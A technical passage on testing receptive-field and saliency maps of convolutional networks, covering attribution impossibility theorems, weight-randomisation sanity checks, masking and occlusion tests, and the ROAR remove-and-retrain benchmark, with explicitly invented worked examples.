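The theorems also assume that part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

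The proof uses that freedom. One can keep the function as it is near the present input and bend it further away until the method returns any number one likes. Two models can then behave differently near the input but receive the same explanation. Any rule that relies on the explanation alone will satisfy

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1,$$

where sensitivity is the rate at which it correctly detects a behaviour and specificity the rate at which it correctly rules it out, both for the worst-case model. Ignoring the explanation and tossing a coin also gives a total of 1.

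Because of completeness, Integrated Gradients can give zero attribution to an input that affects the output. For $y = x(1-x)$, the attribution from a baseline of 0 to an input of 1 is zero because the output is zero at both ends. But the slope at 1 is −1, so the output does depend on $x$ there.

#### Whether they apply to a claim about location

The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues apply to the claim that an output pixel depends on a certain part of the image. They cover the task of deciding whether the output changes at all when an input varies over a given range, and they extend from single inputs to groups. They therefore apply to receptive-field maps made with Integrated Gradients or SHAP, and replacing gradients with one of these methods is not a reliable fix for saturation.

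The impossibility theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues do not cover maps made with the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, because neither method is complete. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that, for sufficiently small changes, the gradient can reliably separate inputs that the output responds to from inputs that it hardly responds to.

That guarantee uses one distance for a whole class of differentiable models, which works only if there is a limit on how sharply the models bend. For example, the function $ax^2$ has a slope of zero at $x = 0$ for every $a$, but a large enough $a$ makes the output change substantially over any distance chosen in advance. The guarantee does hold for a single network, but the distance may be tiny, since a ReLU network has kinks close to almost any input.

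None of these results undermines the theoretical receptive field. A pixel with no path to the output cannot affect it, so a model class with that architecture excludes the functions the proof requires.

Bilodeau and colleagues also mention a proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that, when a model is piecewise linear, no complete method (one whose values add up to the output) can depend only on the weights. The gradient is constant within each linear piece, but it is not complete. That is a good tradeoff for measuring a receptive field, because finding which inputs affect the output doesn't require the values to add up to it.

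#### The experiments are less reassuring

Bilodeau and colleagues tested five methods, including the gradient and SmoothGrad, on real networks. For each image dataset, they trained ten classifiers and examined 20 test images and a sample of 10 pixels. They varied each pixel by up to 10% of its range in either direction, keeping the other pixels fixed, and recorded how much the output varied. A pixel counted as influential if this variation exceeded the 80th percentile of a larger sample. They then tested whether the size of each method's attributions identified the influential pixels.

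The gradient and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better than guessing on tables of data, such as credit applications, but every method was close to guessing on the images. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tables may be simpler, which would make their gradients a better guide to larger changes.

This is stronger evidence against gradient maps than the theorems are, because the task resembles the measurement of a receptive field. The maps should work better for an output pixel, because influence on it normally declines with distance, which makes central and distant pixels much easier to tell apart. A classifier's influential pixels may be anywhere in the image. The SmoothGrad setting may also have been unfavourable, since the noise, as written, has a variance of 0.1 on pixels scaled to between 0 and 1, or a standard deviation of about 32% of the pixel range, but this would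 not explain why the plain gradient also did badly. The result supports the advice of Hilburn and colleagues to use such maps for the general extent of a field and not to compare individual pixels.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the network on many changed inputs instead. If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of input, and the question is whether it rises by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere within a distance $\delta$, then $n$ random trials detect the effect with a probability of

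$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never give a false alarm. With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five trials are enough for 92%. The number needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that vary independently, and for ten pixels they put it at roughly 20,000. Testing every combination of changes in a distant region is therefore impossible, and a practical test has to choose a few realistic ones.

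## Testing the map by repeating it and by randomising the weights

Several checks on the map need only the trained network and the inputs used to make it, with almost no retraining. Tests with an exact answer come first because they catch mistakes in the code. Repeating the measurement then shows how precise it is, and replacing the weights with random ones shows how much of the receptive field comes from training.

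### Tests with an exact answer

The first test is whether every derivative outside the theoretical field is exactly zero. A stronger test also checks the inside of the field. It uses a copy of the network with every weight set to one, every bias set to zero, no normalisation layers, and average pooling in place of max pooling over the same windows. With positive inputs, all the ReLUs are active and nothing cancels, so one backward pass should give nonzero derivatives everywhere inside the theoretical field and zero outside it. If the nonzero region has a different size, the calculation of the field or the indexing is wrong. For GREMLIN, this check would take seconds and would settle whether the field is 48 pixels wide, as Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn give it, or alternates between 46 and 54.

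The next test uses a small linear network whose field is easy to calculate by hand. With three layers, kernels three wide and all weights equal to one, the gradients along a row must be proportional to 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1. The same map tests the code that measures the field's size. Luo and colleagues' formula for the standard deviation is exact for equal weights at any depth, even where the shape is not yet close to a Gaussian. Here it gives 1.41 pixels. If the code returns 1.07, it is squaring the gradients somewhere.

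A test with symmetric kernels can't detect a reversed map. With weights of 1, 2 and 4 from left to right in each layer, two layers must give 1, 4, 12, 16, 16. If the code returns these numbers in reverse order, it has flipped the map.

A linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$ gives an exact test of SmoothGrad too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the gradient and SmoothGrad both return the weights $w$ for such a model, so one noisy copy of the input, at any noise level, should give the same map as 1,000 copies. If the map's values grow or shrink with the number of copies, the code divides by the wrong number.

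The final test is to shift a real image and the output pixel by the product of all the strides, which is 8 pixels for GREMLIN, and recompute the trained network's map. The map should move by the same amount and otherwise be unchanged, apart from rounding, as long as the output pixel's receptive field doesn't reach the image border. If it changes in any other way, the network probably contains a layer that uses the whole image or information about absolute position.

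### Varying one thing at a time

Once the code passes, the next step is to check how much the result depends on partly arbitrary choices. Hilburn and colleagues found that GREMLIN's maps varied with the noise, the scene and the output pixel. It is better to change one of these at a time and hold the others fixed, because changing them together would not show which one caused the difference.

| What changes | Good result | Bad result |
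|---|---|---|
| Noise draw | The radius varies by much less than the differences of interest | The variation is as large as those differences |
| Number of copies | The average radius stays the same from 50 to 200 to 800 copies | The radius drifts in one direction |
| Noise level | The radius changes little over a reasonable range | The radius keeps growing or shrinking |
| Input | Scenes of the same kind have similar radii | Some scenes have very different radii, and no known grouping explains them |
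| Output pixel | Interior pixels agree, after allowing for the pooling grid | Interior pixels differ even when averaged over many scenes |
| Training seed | Separately trained networks have similar radii | The radius differs from one network to the next |

The checks in the first two rows detect different errors. Variation between noise draws is random and shrinks with more copies. If the result drifts as the number of copies increases, it has a bias, such as the residual floor in signed SmoothGrad, which averaging many short runs won't remove. Reusing the same noise draws helps when comparing two noise levels or two networks, because part of the random error cancels in the difference.

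GREMLIN's theoretical field depends on the output pixel's position in the pooling grid, so the best pixels to compare are a multiple of 8 apart. Plotting the radius against the distance to the nearest edge tests the effect of the border. For a field 54 pixels wide, the curve can change within about 27 pixels of the edge, where padding replaces part of the image, but it should be flat beyond that. A change farther from the edge suggests the same causes as a failed shift test.

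Unlike the other checks, varying the training seed requires several trained networks. Many groups already have them because they train a few copies to report an average accuracy. If the copies give similar maps, that supports a claim about this design trained on this data. Without that agreement, the claim should cover only the network that was measured. Networks that predict equally well can rely on different neighbouring pixels, so maps that disagree can all be correct.

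A radius doesn't describe the detail inside the field. We can test that detail by splitting the noisy copies into two halves, averaging the gradients for each half and correlating the two maps. Before correlating them, we subtract each map's average value at each distance from the centre, because the bell shape they share would otherwise produce a high correlation by itself. If the remaining correlation is near zero, the bright spots are noise.

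### Sampling error and real variation: an invented example

Suppose someone chooses six scenes at random and runs SmoothGrad four times on each, with fresh noise every time. For each run, they measure the radius that holds half the total absolute gradient. All the numbers here are invented.

| Scene | Four runs, in pixels | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9.6, 10.2, 10.1, 10.5 | 10.1 |
| B | 12.3, 11.8, 12.5, 11.8 | 12.1 |
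| C | 8.7, 9.2, 9.0, 8.7 | 8.9 |
| D | 10.9, 11.5, 11.0, 11.4 | 11.2 |
| E | 13.6, 14.3, 13.7, 14.0 | 13.9 |
| F | 9.5, 9.9, 9.4, 10.0 | 9.7 |

Within a scene, the runs have an average variance of 0.10, or a standard deviation of about 0.3 pixels. This is sampling error, since only the noise changed. The six scene means have a variance of 3.31. A small part of that is also sampling error, because each mean comes from only four runs. Subtracting it leaves the real variation between scenes:

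$$s_{\text{real}}^2 = s_{\text{means}}^2 - \frac{s_{\text{runs}}^2}{R} = 3.31 - \frac{0.10}{4} \approx 3.29,$$

where $R$ is the number of runs per scene. The real standard deviation is about 1.8 pixels, six times the sampling error of a single run. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the data provides no evidence that the scenes differ.

The overall mean is 11.0 pixels. Its 95% interval has to use the six scene means, not the 24 runs, because four runs on one scene say nothing about other scenes. With the $t$ value of 2.57 for six observations, the interval is

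$$11.0 \pm 2.57 \times \frac{1.82}{\sqrt{6}} = 11.0 \pm 1.9,$$

or 9.1 to 12.9 pixels. Treating all 24 runs as independent would give 10.3 to 11.7, which is far too narrow.

This interval is for the average radius. If the radii are roughly Gaussian across scenes, the interval for one new scene is much wider, about 6 to 16 pixels. A forecaster who wants to know how far influence reaches in tomorrow's storm needs the wider interval.

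More noisy copies would barely help, because sampling error makes up less than 1% of the variance between the scene means. Running 24 different scenes once each would take the same amount of computation and narrow the interval for the average to about ±0.8 pixels. The scenes have to be independent, though, so all the satellite images from one storm or one day should count as one observation.

When the radii are strongly skewed, a bootstrap is safer than the $t$ formula. It draws six scenes at random from the original six, allowing repeats, calculates their mean radius, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval covers the middle 95% of those means. Six scenes are too few for this to work well, but a few dozen are usually enough.

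### The weight-randomisation test

Repetition can't show whether a map depends on anything the network learned. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, gives the same picture every time without using a network. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that some popular saliency maps looked strikingly similar to an edge detector's output, and devised a test to tell the two apart.

They computed a map for a trained classifier, replaced trained weights with random ones, and computed the map again for the same image. They did this in three ways:

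- replacing all the weights at once;
- replacing them in stages, from the output layer down to the input, which took 17 stages for Inception v3;
- replacing one layer at a time and leaving the others as trained.

If the map hardly changes when the weights are randomised, it can't be explaining what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues measured the change with rank correlations, with and without the signs, and with two measures of image similarity, including the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches. They tested Inception v3 on ImageNet and smaller networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

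The plain gradient passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass, failed because its maps barely changed however many layers were randomised. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high, but the correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost immediately.

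SmoothGrad maps also changed a great deal. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, counts this as a pass but notes that the final map looks like the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise, even though the network has learned nothing.

Adebayo and colleagues explain how this can happen with a very simple network, which applies one random 3×3 kernel, a ReLU and a sum over the whole image. If $a_{i,j}$ is 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 where it isn't, the gradient at a pixel is

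$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,j}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{k,l}.$$

The gradient is constant in a uniform area because the same units are active throughout, and it changes near an edge because the pattern of active units changes. The same thing happens within the receptive field of a single output pixel. A weather network's gradient map could therefore follow the edge of a cloud even if the network hasn't learned to use cloud edges. A map from an untrained copy of the network would show whether the outline appears without learning.

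### Disputes over the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some methods failed the randomisation test because of the images used. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map of a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map of a random network may well highlight it too. If both do, their similarity can't be used to judge the method.

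Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should look different from the untrained one. In one task, they placed photographs from two groups of objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Maps of an untrained network covered both photographs, while maps of the trained network covered only the espresso. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test as clearly as the plain gradient. They conclude that the randomisation test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

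A second problem is that the scores favour noisy maps, such as raw gradients. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that random, uncorrelated maps get nearly the best possible SSIM score, because two images of pure noise have little in common. Part of the gradients' good result therefore comes from noise and not from sensitivity to the weights.

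Binder and colleagues also show that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. The lower layers still respond strongly to the same parts of the image, and large activations tend to dominate the random layers that follow. If one group of units is at least five times as active as another group of the same size, the chance that the weaker group contributes more to the next unit is at most about 6%. Skip connections preserve even more of the original behaviour. Randomising one late layer of a ResNet-34 left its class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should hardly have changed. They recommend using the test only to decide whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank methods that pass.

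Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the scores. Their first version averages each map over noisy copies of the input before comparing it, and the results settled at about 50 copies. Averaging made gradient maps considerably more similar before and after randomisation, which supports the claim that noise had made them seem more sensitive to randomisation than they were. Their second version randomises every layer and measures how much the entropy of the map's values rises. This avoids comparing two maps, but entropy depends only on how often each value occurs, not where, so it is poorly suited to receptive fields. The maps from every method they tested changed to some degree, so every method passed if the test is treated as yes-or-no.

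Researchers still use the test despite the dispute. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, lists it among the established metrics. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the test's published shortcomings and uses it as one diagnostic among others. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers and scores the change as one minus the absolute correlation between the maps. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) reports scores at or near zero for Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, on every architecture. These scores are nominally excellent, but the paper concludes that the metrics don't suit Grad-CAM.

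### Why similarity to an untrained map is not a failure

The usual scores are misleading for receptive fields because the maps from a trained and an untrained network are bound to look alike. Luo and colleagues showed that an untrained convolutional network already has a centred, roughly Gaussian field. A trained network's field is centred on the same pixel and usually fades outwards as well.

Suppose the untrained field is a round Gaussian with a standard deviation of 9 pixels and the trained one has a standard deviation of 6, so training has more than halved the field's area. Both maps rank the pixels in the same order, from the centre outwards, so their rank correlation is 1. Their cosine similarity, which uses the actual values, is still $2 \times 9 \times 6/(9^2 + 6^2) = 0.92$. By the ordinary reading of the test, these high similarities mean the map fails badly, even though it correctly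 shows a large change.

Keeping the signs produces the opposite mistake. The signs in a random network's map are random, so that map's correlation with the trained map will be close to zero. The trained map then passes the test even if training did not change the size of the field.

A gradient clearly depends on the weights, and in a linear network it depends on nothing else. Adebayo and colleagues allow that a map which reflects only the architecture can be useful if knowing the architecture is enough for the task. For a receptive field, the architecture is a legitimate part of the answer, and the useful question is how much training adds to it.

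### The untrained network as a baseline

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating the random network as a null hypothesis. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which researchers using standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Researchers should likewise compare a finding about a trained network with what the same method finds in an untrained network of the same design, because some findings that look impressive compared with pure chance are unimpressive compared with a random network.

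Random networks also differ from one another, so a single one is not enough. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for inspecting Earth-system models, provides a good example. Its developers randomised all the weights at once, using five different seeds. They compared the trained model's maps with those of the random models and, as a control, compared the random models' maps with each other. If trained and random maps differ no more than two random maps do, the difference is not evidence of learning.

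The same idea works with a radius instead of a similarity score. Continuing the invented example, suppose that 39 untrained copies of the network, measured on the same six scenes, have average radii between 12.6 and 14.8 pixels, with a median of 13.7. The trained network's average radius, 11.0 pixels, is smaller than all of them. If training had no effect on the radius, the trained network would be equally likely to have any rank among the 40 networks, so it would have a 2 in 40 chance, or 5%, of being the smallest or the largest. The learned change is about −2.7 pixels, a 20% reduction from the untrained median.

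If the trained network's radius falls in the middle of the range for untrained networks, that would not count against the gradient map. Training may have changed how the network uses the surrounding input without changing how far its receptive field extends. The program may also have failed to load the trained weights, which is easy to check by looking at the predictions.

Several details affect whether the baseline is fair:

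- The untrained networks need the same starting distribution of weights that training used.
- An untrained network has only default statistics for batch normalisation, so run some training images through it first.
- Differentiate the value before any final ReLU, since untrained networks often output zero.
- The overall strength of an untrained map depends on the scale of the starting weights. Divide each map by its total before comparing shapes.

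Other baselines separate different effects of training. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. If the shuffled network has the same radius as the trained one, the sizes of the weights may be enough to explain the field. Checkpoints from one training run show when the field changed. Randomising a single block can show where the learned change lies, although the objections of Binder and colleagues apply. They apply particularly to a U-Net, because its skip connections still carry the same signals around the randomised block.

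### Stable maps that are wrong

In the SmoothGrad example, the edge pixel's gradient changes sign at random. With 40,000 noisy copies, its signed average is about 0.2% of the central value, so practically every run will leave it out at a 1% cutoff. The measured radius will therefore be almost perfectly repeatable but too small, and using more copies will only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

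Inputs that stay saturated in every noisy copy cause the same problem, as do thousands of weak pixels that fall below the cutoff every time. *Dead Salmons* distinguishes several kinds of error, which helps explain this. Repetition deals with estimation error, the variation between samples, seeds and settings. It can't correct a mismatch between the quantity measured, such as an average slope, and the claim, such as how far influence reaches. It also can't choose between explanations that fit the network equally well.

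*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the weight-randomisation test necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass it and still be useless for the task at hand. When Binder and colleagues replaced each method's most highly rated patches of photographs with blurred copies, Guided Backpropagation's patches affected the classifier's output more than the plain gradient's, even though Guided Backpropagation had done badly in the randomisation test and the plain gradient had done well.

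## Testing the map by changing the input or the network

Gradients describe the effect of small changes, so the direct way to test a receptive-field map is to make a large change and measure how the output changes. Replacing part of the input shows what a trained network depends on, and training a new network with less context shows how much context the task needs.

### The masking test

A masking test keeps the input within a radius $r$ of the output pixel and replaces everything farther away with filler. With $x$ for the original input, $x'$ for the filler and $d_i$ for the distance of location $i$ from the output pixel,

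$$x^{(r)}_i = \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } d_i \le r\\ x'_i & \text{if } d_i > r,\end{cases} \qquad D(r) = \operatorname{mean}\left|f(x) - f(x^{(r)})\right|,$$

where the mean is over many inputs. The steps are:

1. Choose an output pixel and a few hundred independent inputs, preferably the ones behind the gradient map.
2. Record the original output for each input.
3. For each of several radii, replace the surroundings, run the network again and record the absolute change in the output.
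4. Plot the average change against $r$, along with a high percentile, since the average can hide a few scenes in which distant pixels matter a lot.
5. Read off the masking radius, which is the smallest radius beyond which the average change stays below a tolerance.

```python
with torch.no_grad():
    original = model(x)[0, c, i, j]
    for r in radii:
        mixed = torch.where(distance <= r, x, filler)
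        change[r].append((model(mixed)[0, c, i, j] - original).abs().item())
```

It is best to fix the tolerance before running the test. The tolerance is in the same units as the output, so it is easier to justify than a threshold set as a share of the largest gradient. For example, a forecaster can say whether an error of 1 dBZ matters.

The change must be exactly zero once the circle covers the whole theoretical field, which is a useful check on the code. The field is square, so the circle must reach the corners to cover it, which takes a radius of about 38 pixels for a field 54 pixels wide.

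With 200 inputs, eight radii and five fillers per input, the test takes 8,200 forward passes. This is more than the 200 forward and backward passes needed for a gradient map, but it still takes little compute on a small network.

The masking radius is the distance within which the input is enough to reproduce the output. Pixels beyond it can still affect the output if they duplicate information from nearby pixels. For example, suppose the output is the larger of a near pixel and a far pixel, and both equal 1. Setting the far pixel to 0 doesn't change the output, so the masking radius excludes it. But if the near pixel were 0, the far pixel would determine the output. Replacing the pixels inside the radius and keeping those outside can reveal this redundancy.

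### What to put in the masked area

Every filling creates an image that the network never saw in training, and the network's response to that strangeness can look like influence.

| Filling | What is unnatural about it | Likely effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or another constant | A flat area with a sharp circular edge | The edge may trigger a response of its own |
| Average value of each channel | A uniform area that may match no real scene | Similar, usually with a weaker edge |
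| Random noise | Speckle with no structure | Units that detect fine detail respond throughout the masked area |
| Blurred copy of the same image | Missing detail | Misses influence that depends on broad averages |
| Content from another real image | A seam, and two scenes that don't belong together | The mismatch may trigger a response |

In GREMLIN's infrared channels, filling the area around a storm with zeros would create a sharp edge between the cold cloud top and what looks like warm ground. Because very sharp cloud edges raise GREMLIN's estimate, the filling could change the estimate a lot even if the removed cloud contained nothing useful.

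A constant value can also have a meaning in medical images, such as black on a chest X-ray, which looks like air. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) addresses this problem when choosing a baseline for methods such as Integrated Gradients. It compares baselines on pressure measurements, chest X-rays and brain scans, and reports that attributions using baselines built from counterfactuals (versions of an input altered to change the prediction) highlighted the relevant pixels better than those using standard baselines.

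When testing a receptive field, it is usually best to replace part of the input with content from another real image, because both parts of the combined image are then natural. The two images should come from similar conditions, such as the same time of day, and each input should be tested with several replacement images. Blending the images over a few pixels softens the seam between them. If blending changes the result a lot, the seam was causing part of the response.

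The sizes of changes from different fillings aren't directly comparable. In a linear network, let $B$ be the contribution of everything outside the circle. Replacing the outside with its average changes the output by $B$ minus its mean, which has variance $\operatorname{Var}(B)$. Replacing it with an independent real image changes the output by $B' - B$, which has variance $2\operatorname{Var}(B)$. The second change therefore has a standard deviation about 41% larger for the same influence. Reporting each curve as a share of its value at $r = 0$ removes this factor.

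### An invented example of disagreement

Suppose a weather network estimates radar echoes, and someone measures both radii on the same 200 scenes, using real content as filler. All the numbers are invented.

| Radius kept, in pixels | Absolute gradient beyond it | Change predicted from gradients | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45% | 4.6 dBZ | 7.0 dBZ |
| 8 | 14% | 1.6 dBZ | 4.3 dBZ |
| 12 | 4% | 0.5 dBZ | 2.6 dBZ |
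| 16 | 1.5% | 0.2 dBZ | 1.3 dBZ |
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.1 dBZ | 0.4 dBZ |
| 24 | 0.1% | 0.0 dBZ | 0.1 dBZ |

The gradient radius, defined as the radius that contains 95% of the absolute gradient, is about 12 pixels. The masking radius, with a tolerance of 0.5 dBZ, is about 20 pixels and encloses 2.8 times the area.

The third column helps to find the cause. It gives the change predicted by the gradients, calculated as the average size of the sum of $g_i(x'_i - x_i)$ over all masked locations, where $g_i$ is the signed gradient. If many weak pixels acting together caused the disagreement, the sum would include their joint effect, and the predicted change at 12 pixels would be close to the measured 2.6 dBZ. The predicted change is only 0.5 dBZ, so the network must be responding to the large change in a way that its gradients don't capture. Either the distant inputs are saturated or the filler is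 causing an artificial response.

Blending the seam lowers the measured change only from 2.6 to 2.4 dBZ, so the seam is not the main cause. The next test changes the values in the masked area only part of the way towards those of the donor scene. At 10% of the way, the output changes by 0.05 dBZ, which matches the gradient-based prediction. Halfway, it changes by 0.9 dBZ, compared with a prediction of 0.25 dBZ. Saturation would produce this kind of response, which starts small and then grows quickly. However, the halfway inputs are two scenes superimposed, so the result is worth confirming with real pairs of scenes that differ mainly in the distant area.

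Both radii are useful. Small calibration errors more than 12 pixels away will hardly affect the estimate, but a storm that appears 16 pixels away may change it noticeably. Image tiles need enough overlap to cover 20 pixels.

The gradient radius can also be larger than the masking radius, for example 20 pixels compared with 12. The distant gradients may come from small, rapid ripples in the output. They may also have opposite signs at neighbouring pixels, so that the effects of realistic changes largely cancel and the predicted change is small too. Or the filler may resemble the original too closely, which is easy to check by measuring how much the masked inputs changed.

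### Occluding one patch at a time

Masking everything beyond a radius measures how far the receptive field extends, but not in which directions. Occlusion produces a map by replacing one small patch at a time and recording the change in the output for each patch position.

*ParseNet* (2015) measured an effective receptive field by sliding a small patch of random noise across the input and watching the activation of a chosen layer. This was a year before Luo and colleagues first presented their gradient analysis. In a segmentation network with a theoretical field of 404×404 pixels, the effective field at the last layer barely covered a quarter of the image.

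Occlusion takes one forward pass per position. A 256×256 image divides into 1,024 non-overlapping 8×8 patches, and at most 64 of them include part of the theoretical receptive field of one GREMLIN output pixel. Occluding that field one pixel at a time would take up to 2,916 passes.

Each map takes less computation if one needs maps for many output pixels, because a single pass shows how occluding a patch affects all of them. Several patches can also share a pass if at most one of them can affect any given output pixel. In GREMLIN, patches 64 pixels apart meet this condition. Sixteen of them fit in one image, so 64 passes cover all 1,024 positions for every output pixel.

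Replacing small patches misses influence that is shared or duplicated across them. If the same cold cloud covers ten patches, replacing one may change nothing because the other nine still show the cloud. Larger patches catch more of this influence. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) perturbs the input along coordinated, large-scale patterns instead of in isolated patches. This suits ocean temperatures, which vary together over large areas, and it would suit a receptive field if the main concern is a broad weather system's influence.

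The mask can also follow the objects in the image. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2016) masks either the foreground or the background to study how a network that labels every pixel uses context and shape. This can show whether an object's surroundings matter, but not how far away the useful ones are.

### Retraining with a smaller field

Training new networks with restricted fields tests how large an area of the data contains information useful for the task. If accuracy stops improving at a certain field size, the data beyond it probably adds little useful information, at least for that kind of network. GREMLIN's 1×1 version was an extreme case of this restriction.

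The most useful receptive field size varies widely between tasks. *Adversarial Networks for Spatial Context-Aware Spectral Image Reconstruction from RGB* (2017) estimates a detailed colour spectrum for each pixel of an ordinary photograph. The researchers started with a network that treated every pixel independently and enlarged its field step by step. The gains were marginal beyond 3×3 pixels, and the test error rose beyond 15×15. *Convolutional Pose Machines* (2016), which locates the joints of a human body, found that accuracy improved with the size of the field. One joint helps to locate another, which can be far away.

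In *Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation*, dos Santos Silva and Comin (2026) measured how much context a network needs to mark blood vessels, using 100 microscope images of mouse brains and 40 photographs of human retinas. In one experiment, they varied the network's theoretical receptive field. In another, they trained on separate patches cut from the images, so the network could not use anything outside each patch. They conclude that the networks typically rely on an effective receptive field of about 20 pixels. Global context modestly improved results on the retinal photographs, probably because they show the whole retina, including landmarks such as the optic disc.

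Cutting the images into patches keeps the architecture the same but gives output pixels different amounts of context. A pixel in the middle of a 40-pixel patch has about 20 pixels of context in each direction, while a pixel in the corner has context in only two of the four directions. Scoring only the central pixels would make the results easier to convert into a radius.

Changing the architecture creates a different problem, because a network with a smaller field often has fewer layers or weights. Replacing a 3×3 kernel with a 1×1 kernel removes eight ninths of that layer's kernel weights. A fair comparison requires adding channels to make up for the loss, or using dilation to enlarge the field without adding weights. It also requires training several copies of each network, because differences between random starts can be as large as the effect of widening the field by a few pixels.

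A plateau in accuracy does not determine the effective receptive field of any particular network. Even if a network limited to 20 pixels is as accurate as one that can reach 50, the second network may still depend on pixels 40 away. Only a test on that network, such as masking, can detect this dependence.

### The remove-and-retrain benchmark

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) used retraining to compare methods of ranking pixels. They were concerned that removing pixels lowers a classifier's accuracy both because the image loses information and because it stops resembling the training data.

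The second effect can be large. A trained ResNet-50 got only 0.5% of its answers right on ImageNet photographs in which a random 90% of the pixels had been replaced with the average colour. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%, compared with 76.7% on intact photographs, so most of the information needed for classification was still there. Masking tests that use a constant fill can be distorted by the same effect.

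Their benchmark, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", works as follows:

1. Compute an importance map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five for each method and percentage.
4. Measure their accuracy on altered test images. A larger fall means a better ranking.

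They ran it on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs called Birdsnap and Food 101. The accuracies after removing 90% of the pixels were:

| How the pixels were ranked | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| At random | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| By an edge filter | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| By a single gradient | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| By classic SmoothGrad | 65.0% | 83.1% |
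| By SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| By VarGrad | 9.2% | 15.7% |

Classic SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient, and both did worse than chance. After the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest were removed, the new networks were almost as accurate as on intact photographs. Squaring the noisy gradients before averaging them gave one of the best rankings in the study.

The treatment of signs probably explains part of this. Hooker and colleagues note that squaring gradients ranks pixels in the same order as taking absolute values. Without either step, the pixels with the most negative gradients rank last, so they remain when the top 90% are removed, though they may be among the most influential. Squaring a single gradient was enough to do slightly better than chance.

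The remaining large improvement comes from averaging the squares over 15 noisy copies, which Hooker and colleagues can't fully explain. They observe that the mean gradient is often much smaller than the mean squared gradient, which would explain why VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared give similar maps. It also means that much of the gradient changes from one noisy copy to the next, and a signed average discards that part.

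#### Objections to it

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network being tested is different from the one that produced the map. Redundant information is another limitation, because accuracy may not fall until every copy is removed. They removed several different fractions of the pixels partly to detect these delayed drops.

Removing pixels can also add information. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If a method removes exactly the pixels of a bird, it leaves a bird-shaped hole that the retrained network may recognise, so a very good map could receive a poor score.

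The benchmark may also favour smooth maps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), two methods with smooth maps scored slightly better than a more detailed one. When the researchers smoothed the detailed map, its score became similar to those of the other two. This is probably because a smooth map removes whole areas, including neighbouring pixels that hold the same information, while a detailed map leaves some of those pixels in place. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects.

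The computation needed for retraining limits how widely people can use this test. The original study needed 540 altered datasets and five networks for each. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used the small photographs of CIFAR-10 because so much retraining was impractical on ImageNet.

#### What it implies for one output pixel

ROAR's results support averaging magnitudes instead of signed values for finding influential pixels. They are weaker evidence about the size of a receptive field, because ROAR uses only the order of the pixels. The absolute and squared versions of a single gradient map rank the pixels identically, so they would get the same score, although their widths can differ by 40%.

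Classification also differs from estimating one output pixel. A photograph contains many clues to its label, so a network can classify it well from a random tenth of the pixels. An output pixel usually depends most on the input pixels nearest to it, so ranking input pixels by distance alone might do well. A useful test would have to compare the gradient map with that ranking.

ROAR is also awkward to apply to a network that outputs images. Each output pixel has its own map, so removing the important pixels for one also removes pixels that matter for its neighbours. To avoid this, one would have to train networks that predict a single location. Removing all pixels beyond a certain distance from that location turns this into the restricted-field experiment, which is much easier to interpret.

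### Benchmarks with known answers

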